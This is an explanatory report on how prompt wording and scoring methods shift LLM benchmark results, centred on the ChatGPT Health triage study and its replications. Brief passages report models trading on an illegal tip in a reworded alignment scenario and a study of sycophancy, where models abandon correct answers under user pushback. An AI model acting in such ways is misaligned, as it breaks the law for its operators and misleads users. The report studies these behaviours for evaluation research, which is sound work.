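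The MMLU figure may reflect the synonyms more than the models. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of a theory, so a student who knew the theory well could reasonably hesitate over the second. The language model that wrote the synonyms had been told to preserve technical terms but failed to do so here. MMLU is full of technical vocabulary, and if such errors were common, they would explain much of the difference from Brittlebench, where changing the words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.1 points and no Qwen3 model's score by more than 0.6 without worked examples.

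Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) and less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU result is less alarming than it sounds because the smallest models' scores could hardly fall. One model started at 13.3%, and another at 25.7%, about what guessing would give.

MMLU rankings barely changed. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement with the original ranking was 0.98 after the synonyms and 0.99 after the new sentence structures. For the other two benchmarks, it ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Models can therefore lose many points to rewording and still rank in nearly the same order, provided that they all lose similar amounts.

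### One instruction in several wordings

A later test of newer models avoids most of these doubts about meaning and marking. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to answer short questions in an exact number of words, and a program counted the words. Each model answered each of 100 questions three times under every wording of the rule.

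The eleven models in the main analysis produced the right length 49.5% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", but only 28.9% of the time when told "Avoid using any number of words other than N". In a follow-up with nine models, an ordinary positive instruction did nearly as badly as this awkward negative one. Compliance was 54.9% with the original instruction, 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", and 33.8% with the "avoid" version.

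The wording also changed which model ranked first. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under the plain instruction but fifth under "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Excluding ties, that wording reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs. Counting words is a narrow skill that is hard for these models, so the effect may not be the same size for advice about savings. But the result shows that fairly recent models can respond very differently to two instructions that a person would treat as the same.

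*AlienBench* (2026), a creativity benchmark in which models invent living creatures, includes a small rewording test of even newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The test compares the original prompt with five handwritten alternatives. Because the task has no correct answer, the test measures changes in how unusual the creatures are, which is quite different from measuring the accuracy of advice.

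### Rewording an alignment evaluation

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users want, for example by staying honest or refusing to break the law. Testers often run one long scenario many times and report how often the model behaves badly. The wording of that scenario therefore affects the result far more than the wording of any one question in a benchmark with thousands.

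Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, reworded a well-known scenario in which a model plays a trading agent at a struggling company, receives an illegal tip about a merger, and must decide whether to trade on it. They wrote 36 versions, changing the names, the punctuation and formatting, the wording of sentences, or the whole text, and ran each version 300 times on seven models.

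Changes in wording and grammar affected the results most, more than changes in formatting did. Llama 3.3 70B's violation rate varied by 88.7 percentage points. Some full rewrites also altered small details, such as the size of the stock's loss, so they did not strictly preserve meaning. Changing the company's name does not have this problem. According to the longer write-up, Aithos Foundation's *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Llama broke the law in 43.0% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Each version had 300 runs, so chance cannot explain the 45-point gap.

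The Claude and GPT models stayed near zero throughout. This is reassuring about insider trading, but a scenario in which a model almost never misbehaves is a weak test of whether wording matters. The same model might be less consistent in a scenario with a stronger incentive to misbehave.

The four models that broke the law did so more often in the original published scenario than on average across all versions, so a tester who used only the original would have overestimated how often these models break the law. The original may contain cues that the rewrites removed, or the models may have learned from the paper that described it.

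Rewording prompts can also show how detailed a conclusion the data support. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measures sycophancy, here a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user pushes back. It compares several types of pressure, with three extra paraphrases of each. The differences between types were 2.1 times as large as the differences between paraphrases of the same type. That was enough to identify the two most effective types of pressure, but not to rank all the weaker ones.

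Rewording hardly changes the results of some evaluations. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) presents choices such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. A language model reworded 285 of these questions, and two judge models rejected the faulty versions, leaving 262. Four recent models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living creature first. However, this is an overall rate, so opposite changes on individual questions could have cancelled out.

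## Whether the sensitivity lies in the model or in the scoring

A score can change with the wording of a prompt even when the model's answer stays the same. The scoring program usually checks for one wording, and a new prompt can lead the model to word the same answer differently. In the fictional example below, the savings question has three endings, and the program accepts only "Answer:" followed by the letter C.

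| End of the prompt | Model's output | Program's mark | A person's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reply in the form 'Answer: [letter]'." | Answer: C | Right | Right |
| "Which account do you choose?" | The regular saver account. | Wrong | Right |
| "Your response:" | Option C, because you can pay in £200 a month. | Wrong | Right |

If the tester wrote the scoring program for the first prompt and reused it for the other two, a model that always picks the right account could score 100% with one prompt and 0% with the others.

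Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies arose in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates per benchmark. Where a standard automatic scoring method existed, they compared it with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and it decided whether the two answers matched.

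One of the automatic methods counts overlapping words. If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", it gets half marks. Another, likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model gives to the options as continuations of the prompt and takes the most probable option as the model's choice, without using a written answer. This works if the model would start its reply with the option. But one of the twelve templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The most likely next word is then "I", and the probabilities of the options in that position poorly predict which one the model would choose.

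A mismatch of this kind can greatly lower a model's measured score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one Qwen3 model on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth, which took the letter probabilities from a position where the model did not reliably put its answer letter, gave 21.1%, slightly below chance. A similar comparison produced a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a tester can't correct for the problem by adding a fixed amount to every model's score.

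Rigid marking can also distort a comparison that uses only one prompt. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics, almost all because the scoring program could not find the answer. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, almost all because the program found the answer but failed to match it to the key. As a result, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places in the ranking.

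### How much sensitivity a judge removes

Hua and colleagues' most striking result is for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC school science test. With likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, and the standard deviation was 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points with the judge. Of the other three open models, all but Qwen2 also became much steadier on this benchmark.

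The same happened with older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the average score from 37% to 56%. Some of the large spreads that earlier studies reported for Llama-2 models may therefore also come from scoring.

Rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. Both methods use the same four models, except on MATH, where they use all seven models.

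| Benchmark | Automatic scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A tester does not always need a judge. MATH's marking program, which checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, gave rankings as steady as the judge's.

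The results on GPQA are less encouraging. With four models, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.8, so 0.50 still reflects considerable reordering. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for the judge with all seven models, but they have no likelihood scores for the three commercial models, and adding clearly stronger models makes a ranking more stable anyway.

The best evidence against the broad version of Hua and colleagues' claim comes from their own human markers. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Rigid matching can't be the reason, because people did the marking. On the other 73%, the answers were all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates hardly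 matter.

Some of those changes have other causes. For instance, the MATH templates came with different worked examples, and the students often disagreed about NarrativeQA. Still, I think the data support a narrower conclusion than the paper's: average scores and rankings are often much steadier than they appear under rigid scoring, but the answers to individual questions still change.

### When a format error is a real error

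A judge would accept all three answers in the savings example, which is right if a customer is going to read them. If another program takes the letter and opens the account, only the first answer works. (The next section covers a dispute about making a medical chatbot answer with a single letter.)

In the 2026 workshop paper *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured whether models understood a task separately from whether they followed the required format. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and reply in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Each reply had to contain the category, a short phrase copied from the article and a list of three copied terms, and nothing else. They worded the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times.

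Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category under the original instructions and each rewording about 94% to 95% of the time, so it would have looked stable if only the category were scored. But its share of fully valid replies was 50.3% with the original and 0.7%, 58.0% and 8.1% with the three rewordings. For example, it correctly labelled a golf story "Sports" under two wordings, but under one of them it left out the square brackets around the list, so a program could not read the reply.

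Chance can't explain drops of that size. When Maiti and Chowdhury repeated the original instructions, Qwen's replies were either all valid or all invalid across all three runs for 91% of articles. The problem depended on the model, though. Mistral-7B's share of valid replies stayed between 41% and 44% under all four wordings.

A company can use software that restricts a model to valid JSON or repairs invalid JSON, and the study tested neither. But a company that relies on the raw output should count a format error as a failure, even when the model understood the task.

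### Judges are sensitive to wording too

Replacing a rigid scoring program with a judge model adds a second prompt to the test. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of rewording that prompt. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions. In one pair, the instructions began "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both asked for a yes or no. The researchers also sent each instruction twice unchanged, to subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency from the effect of rewording.

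On average, rewording lowered a judge's agreement with itself by:

- 3.4 points when it chose the more relevant of two passages
- 4.5 points when it chose the better of two responses
- 5.7 points when it decided whether a statement was true
- 18.1 points when it rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

The first two effects might be too small to matter in practice after accounting for the similarity between models from the same company. Much of the last effect comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ratings to switch between. When the team grouped the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Testers should probably use a yes-or-no question when they can.

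The subtraction can mislead if a judge is very inconsistent to begin with. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time through a direct connection, but only 68.4% of the time inside agent software. Although the judge was less reliable inside the software, the measured effect of rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points because there was less agreement for rewording to reduce.

These results don't overturn Hua and colleagues' findings. Their judge was given the correct answer, which made its task easier than rating a summary. When they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, most scores hardly changed. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 2.0 points when it marked its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked them. The choice of judge can therefore affect how sensitive a model looks. Hua and colleagues did not report rewording the judge's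 instructions.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues offer an alternative that takes no instructions, so there is no wording to vary. They trained a small classifier to compare a model's answer with the correct one. It agreed with their reference labels on 98.5% of MMLU answers, compared with 88.1% for pattern matching. On questions about a passage, it agreed on only 88% to 91% of answers. The labels came from a larger model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. This kind of classifier needs a known correct answer, so it can't mark open-ended advice.

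### What changes inside the model

Two studies from 2026 look for sensitivity in the model's internal calculations. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces lists of numbers called hidden states, which the next layer uses as input. The final hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, estimate how far two equivalent prompts can push those probabilities apart. Their formula is approximately

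change in log probability ≤ steepness × distance

The distance is how far apart the two prompts' hidden states are, and the steepness is how quickly the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. When both are small, the log probability can't differ much between the two prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The steepness fell, but not enough to keep the limit on that difference small. Typos usually moved the hidden states further than paraphrases did, which fits the Brittlebench results.

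A high limit allows a large change but does not show that one happens, so Liu and Chu also intervened directly. They ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state partway through with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without the replacement and 0.73 when they made it three quarters of the way through. In ordinary probabilities, the gap fell from a factor of about 12 to about 2. The direction of this result is not surprising, since a model that continues from the other prompt's hidden state should produce output closer to that prompt's.

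A more serious problem is that Liu and Chu measured the probability of the correct letter as the very next token. Some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others don't. If a model would write "The answer is C" after one template and "C" after another, the probability of "C" as the next token changes a lot while the answer stays the same. Hua and colleagues found the same weakness in likelihood scoring. Liu and Chu also tested only small models, with up to 4 billion parameters.

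Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models by hiding words. They hid every combination of the chosen words in a question and its options, and recorded how strongly the model favoured the correct answer each time. From these scores they calculated "interactions", the effects that words have together beyond their separate effects. For two words, the formula is

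interaction = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither

Suppose the words are "no" and "withdrawals", and the scores are 1.5 with both, 0.3 with "no" alone, −0.4 with "withdrawals" alone and 0.2 with neither. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.8, so the model uses the phrase as a unit. The score with every word hidden plus all the interactions equals the model's full score.

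The team then made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and recalculated the interactions. When the model's answer changed, about half of the important interactions switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, most either switched or changed in size by more than a factor of two. Larger models, models trained to follow instructions, and models given worked examples in the prompt were steadier.

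I don't think these changes in interactions matter to a customer who gets the same correct advice either way. Many different sets of interactions can add up to the same score. The changes could matter as a warning about other wordings. Across the 50 models, those with less stable interactions also tended to give less consistent answers. But this comparison between models doesn't show that unstable interactions on one question predict a wrong answer to its next rewording. A tester can check that more directly by trying the rewording.

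A change in wording can lower the probability of an answer without changing which answer is most likely. If the probability of the regular saver account falls from 95% under one wording to 55% under another, the advice stays the same at temperature 0. At temperature 1, wrong recommendations rise from about 5% of runs to about 45%, which a tester who runs each wording once could easily miss. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were more stable across prompts when they were more confident, so questions where the top answer has only a small lead are worth testing again.

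### How to tell the two sources apart

A tester can separate most scoring effects from changes in the model's answers by keeping the outputs and marking them again:

1. Save every output in full, with its prompt and the reason the model stopped. Run at least one wording twice.
2. Check for answers that hit the length limit. No scoring method can recover an answer that the model never reached. In one of Verma's tests, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59% of replies and gave a score of 52%, compared with 93% at 1,024 tokens.
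3. Mark the same outputs with a strict program, a more tolerant program and a judge that has the correct answer. Then reword the judge's instructions and mark them again.
4. Mark a sample by hand, including outputs on which the methods disagree.
5. Compare the marks question by question, as well as the averages.

The hand marking matters because a tolerant rule can be worse than a strict one. Verma used three rules to mark the same saved answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

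Suppose a bank tests 100 savings questions under two wordings and gets these results:

| Scoring method | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict program | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Tolerant program | 92 | 89 | 3 |
| Judge | 91 | 88 | 3 |

If the hand marking supports the judge, about 27 of the 30 lost marks are due to format. The remaining 3 could be the net result of 13 changes, with eight answers going from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If only four answers changed when the bank ran wording 1 twice, the wording probably affects the model's answers.

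Likelihood scoring produces no written answers to mark again, so a tester who has used it must first run the model to collect some. If the bank's software requires the strict format, the scores that matter are still 90 and 60.

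## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its replications

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. Two days later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a team led from the Mount Sinai health system in New York, began testing its triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). They reported in *Nature Medicine* in February that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than they required (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

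The test required ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter. When other researchers gave the same emergency cases to six other models, the under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the wording of the case and the answer format.

### What the testers did

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Three physicians then assigned each of the 60 vignettes to a level of urgency, using published guidelines:

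- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half of the vignettes were clear cases with one correct triage level, and half were edge cases for which the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

All the prompts followed one template. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in up to 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Each vignette had 16 versions, and the team ran each version once in a new conversation, which produced 960 responses.

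In the clear cases, the chatbot did best in the middle of the scale. It chose the right level for 93% of B cases and 77% of C cases, but only 35% of A cases and 48% of D cases. Every mistake on the A cases was overly cautious, though the chatbot didn't advise any of those patients to go to the emergency department.

### How a factorial design isolates one factor

Each vignette had 16 versions, which combined four factors with two settings each. The patient was a man or a woman, and white or Black (the prompt stated race only for Black patients). The other two factors were whether the message mentioned a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport, and whether it reported a remark by a friend or relative about the symptoms.

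A factorial design covers every combination of the settings, here 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The remark appears in eight of the 16 versions. The eight with the remark and the eight without it each have four men and four women, four white and four Black patients, and four messages with a barrier and four without. Because both groups have the same number of women, the difference between the groups still measures the average effect of the remark even if the chatbot is more cautious with women. The same 16 responses also test the other three factors, whereas four separate experiments of that size would need 64 responses.

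The counts below come from the study's supplementary tables. For clear cases, they show how many of the 112 responses with each setting under-triaged a C or D case. For edge cases, they show how many of 240 recommendations differed from the one for the reference patient, a white man with no remark and no barrier.

| Factor | Clear cases: without it | Clear cases: with it | Edge cases: without it | Edge cases: with it |
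|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark by friend or relative | 20 | 15 | 8 | 32 |
| Barrier to care | 19 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| Black patient | 16 | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Woman | 16 | 19 | 18 | 22 |

Only the remark's effect in edge cases was statistically significant, with a reported odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The odds of a changed recommendation were 32 to 208 with the remark and 8 to 232 without it, a ratio of about 4.5. The reported ratio is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same vignette, and recommendations changed much more easily for some vignettes than for others.

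A remark from a friend or relative raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, but 30 of the 32 recommendations that changed with a remark were still at a level the physicians accepted. Some remarks played the symptoms down ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), while others raised a false alarm. Of all 40 changes, including the eight without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care. In the clear cases, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark than without one, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither ratio above therefore means that a relative's reassurance made the chatbot eleven times as likely to miss an emergency.

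The results for race and sex are inconclusive. For race, the data fit anything from 8 points less under-triage of Black patients to 14 points more.

A factorial design also cannot measure the effect of anything it keeps constant. All 960 prompts used the same template, apart from the lines for test results, so any effect the template had on the chatbot's answers is part of every figure in the study.

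### The four vignettes behind the 52%

The 52% figure is 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes. The vignettes covered two conditions, an asthma attack that had not responded fully to an inhaler and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

| Vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
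| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, and in every failure the chatbot answered C instead of D. Its explanations often mentioned the danger and then played it down, for example because the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences.

One of the journal's referees objected to the small number of emergencies. In the published *Peer Review File*, the referee also points out that the 16 versions make the test look larger than it is, because most of the variations barely affected the answers. That is a fair criticism. Sixteen near-copies of an asthma case give a good estimate of how the chatbot handles that case, but very little information about other emergencies. (A later section covers confidence limits for clustered responses like these.)

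In reply to the referee, the team tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot chose D in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is likely to develop. This is plausible, but the second group contains only two conditions, so the problem could also be specific to asthma. Adding the textbook cases would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%, and that figure would depend just as much on the choice of cases.

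### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company mainly argued that people use ChatGPT Health over several turns, answering follow-up questions and adding context, while the test required a recommendation after one message.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated this. Their vignettes were complete and clearly written, but real patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice. They argue that if the chatbot under-triages half of emergencies when given complete, clear descriptions, it is unlikely to do better with incomplete ones.

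Their own results don't fit this argument very well. The chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 15 of 32 responses without test results and in 18 of 32 with them. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that missing information makes the chatbot miss more emergencies. Missing information can make a chatbot more cautious. Among patients who could safely stay at home, leaving out the test results raised over-triage from 34% to 95%.

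OpenAI's argument also lacks evidence. The template stopped the chatbot from asking questions, so the study can't show whether asking them would have helped. In the medical trial described at the start of this report, people could hold a full conversation with a model and still did much worse than the model did alone.

### The March replication

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) published the first replication, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, within weeks. They attributed the triage failures to the test's template. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly, on 17 scenarios that language models had written under a doctor's direction.

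With the exam-style instructions, the models chose the right triage level 63.6% of the time. They were right 70.1% of the time when the same scenarios were written as ordinary patients' messages and the models could answer freely. Two judge models converted the free-text answers into answer letters.

The most striking result came from an asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that requiring a letter could cause a model that gives good advice to be scored as failing.

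Other results in the same paper suggest this explanation is incomplete. The two Claude models got the asthma case right every time in both formats. When GPT-5.2 was given *Nature Medicine*'s exact prompts for the symptoms-only vignettes and had to answer with a letter, it chose emergency care in all 16 versions of the asthma case and all 16 of the DKA case. The forced letter therefore caused failures with one description of an asthma attack but not with another.

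Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on the exact prompts, recommending emergency care in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 DKA versions. In the DKA case, it recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a friend's or relative's remark, but in only one of the eight with such a remark. The remark had not had this effect on ChatGPT Health in clear cases. A factor that has little effect on one system can have a large effect on another, which is a good reason to repeat factorial tests on each.

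### The October replication

By October the researchers had a much better design. They used the original 60 vignettes, in the version for the reference patient, and rewrote each as a message that a patient might send, keeping all the facts. A physician checked the rewrites and judged 54 of the 60 fully faithful. The team replaced eight before the main test. Six models then answered in four matched formats:

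| Format | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact original prompt, with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient wording, with a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This is a small factorial design, with two wordings and two forms of answer. Dropping the letter barely changed overall accuracy with the original wording, but lowered it by 5.7 points with the patient wording. Testers need all four combinations, because a tester who had tried only the original wording would have concluded that the form of the answer hardly matters.

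The October results reversed those from March. Patients' messages with free-text answers now did worse than the exam-style prompt, and requiring a letter answer helped. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation generally restores triage accuracy, and they give three reasons for the change. First, some of the March messages had left out measurements, while the October ones kept every fact. Second, the March comparison had removed the models' system prompt along with the letter requirement, so it could not separate their effects. Third, judges had to fit each free-text answer to a letter.

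The emergency column varies much more than overall accuracy, partly because it covers only four vignettes. The other models' under-triage rate of 16.7% isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the 16.7% covers only the reference version of each vignette and the 52% covers all 16 versions. On the reference version, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies, and with so few cases that 25% is hardly different from 16.7%.

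### Whether the advice changed or only its score

The symptoms-only DKA case shows why the free-text answers were hard to grade. When the models had to reply to the patient's message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs. In free text, they typically wrote that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. One judge graded 3 of the 12 answers as D, the other graded 6 as D, and both graded the rest as C.

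The scale has no letter for that advice, because "today" is sooner than C's 24 to 48 hours but less urgent than D's "now". A patient with a high reading would also end up in the emergency department anyway. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. In the format that kept the original wording, one judge scored one of the six answers to this case as D, and the other scored five of them as D.

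Conditional advice was common. Across all the free-text answers to patients' messages, about 60% made the next step depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. (These counts come from keyword searches, so they are approximate.)

The team also had a physician audit 24 of the responses, most of them difficult, and re-examine 15 disputed ones. In all 15, the physician read the model's recommendation the same way as at least one of the judges, so the disagreement was about the answer key and not simply a result of judges misreading the answers. In fewer than half of those cases, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range. For the symptoms-only asthma and DKA cases, the physician considered C appropriate and the sampled advice safe.

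This doesn't show that the key is wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians agreed almost perfectly, worked from published guidelines, and regarded both conditions as emergencies that no experienced clinician would delay treating. But one of the three had compiled the guidelines for all of them, so their ratings were less independent than they look. The audit relied on one physician and a small sample chosen for its difficulty. Additional independent physicians would have to rate the vignettes to settle the matter.

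The design would have a problem even with a perfect answer key. The models wrote a new response in each format, and judges scored only the free-text answers, so the gap between 50.0% and 20.8% could have two causes. Having to choose a letter may have made a model's advice more cautious, or the model may have given the same advice both times and the judge scored the free-text version as less urgent. Both may also have contributed. The formats also differed in whether they allowed an explanation. The original prompt asked for one as well as a letter, while the patient wording with a letter allowed none.

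A tester could get closer to an answer by letting the model write its advice first and then asking it, in the same conversation, which letter fits best. If the model chose D for advice that a judge had marked C, a change in the advice could not explain the difference, because both letters would refer to the same text.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the cause inside three small open models, using the same 60 vignettes. While a model read the patient's story, a simple classifier could use its internal activity to tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whether or not the model had to answer with a letter. Just before the model produced its letter, the activity distinguished emergencies less clearly, and the medical features the team identified were inactive. The format therefore seems to matter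 most when the model chooses its answer, although the team could not rule out differences in how it reads the case.

The effect also differed between the models. Gemma 3 4B was 17 points more accurate in free text than with a letter, while the larger Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate.

### Changes to the way patients write

Ramaswamy and colleagues changed who the patient was and what other people had said, but kept the writing tidy. In *The Medium is the Message*, an earlier study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) also changed the writing. They took patients' questions from a set of cancer cases and an online medical forum, and made nine changes that should not affect the treatment. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put the text in capitals or lower case, and rewrote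 it in uncertain or colourful language.

Four models, including GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models, answered the original and altered messages. The team recorded whether each answer recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a doctor, or using further medical resources such as tests.

All nine changes made the models more likely to alter their advice about managing at home. The increase was 12.9 percentage points for colourful language, 9.8 for uncertain language, 7.0 for typos and 6.4 for extra spaces. The direction of these changes matters more to a patient than how often they occur. On the same question, colourful language raised the rate of advice towards less care by 6.5 points and extra spaces by 3.6, while the 1.0-point increase for typos was not statistically significant. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

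The results for spaces and typos are easier to trust than those for tone. A simple program inserted the spaces and typos, but Llama-3-8B, a small model, wrote the colourful and uncertain versions. If the rewording made a pain sound worse or a symptom less certain, a change in the advice could be reasonable, since a doctor might also respond to a patient's uncertainty.

The October replication does not necessarily contradict this study. Gourabathina and colleagues counted changed recommendations, while the replication measured accuracy, which can hide many such changes. Accuracy rose slightly when patient wording replaced the original and the models still had to choose a letter, but 32 answers were right only with the patient wording and 13 only with the original. The replication also used much newer models and clear, correctly spelt rewrites. Nobody has yet put typos and emotional language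 into the 60 triage vignettes, which would be an easy and useful addition.

### How much one template can support

The replications tested other models, some of them considerably more capable than the small GPT-5 model that ran ChatGPT Health in January, so their results do not rule out a weakness in the product. When the product got this template and these asthma cases, it chose C in 28 of 32 responses, and its explanations generally matched that answer. This is a weakness unless one agrees with the auditing physician that C was acceptable. But it involves only one kind of case, and the study does not show that the product misses half of the emergencies its users bring to it.

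The study's other safety finding depends less on the letter. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, the product is supposed to show a banner with a link to a crisis line. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the prompt also contained normal laboratory results. Ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts never triggered the banner. No judge had to interpret the responses to determine whether it appeared.

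Ramaswamy and colleagues also say that the banner appeared less reliably in the more serious cases, but the evidence for this is weak. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 where the patient had active thoughts but no method. Each group had three scenarios, and the banner appeared in only one of them.

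Under-triage occurs with more than one template. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a later test of respiratory questions that also counted answers with no explicit recommendation. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates come from only 50 responses per model, but they suggest that some models recommend too little care for breathing problems.

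A model's stated confidence does not help identify these errors. After Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for vignette difficulty, ChatGPT Health's confidence did not predict whether it was right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which also used triage levels A to D, the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating each time.

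Good results from a single template are as unreliable as bad ones. A company could choose the patient wording with a letter and advertise 84.4%, or add instructions to raise the score further. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% when Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon it needed treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 66.7% with the same instructions. Each result came from one run per case.

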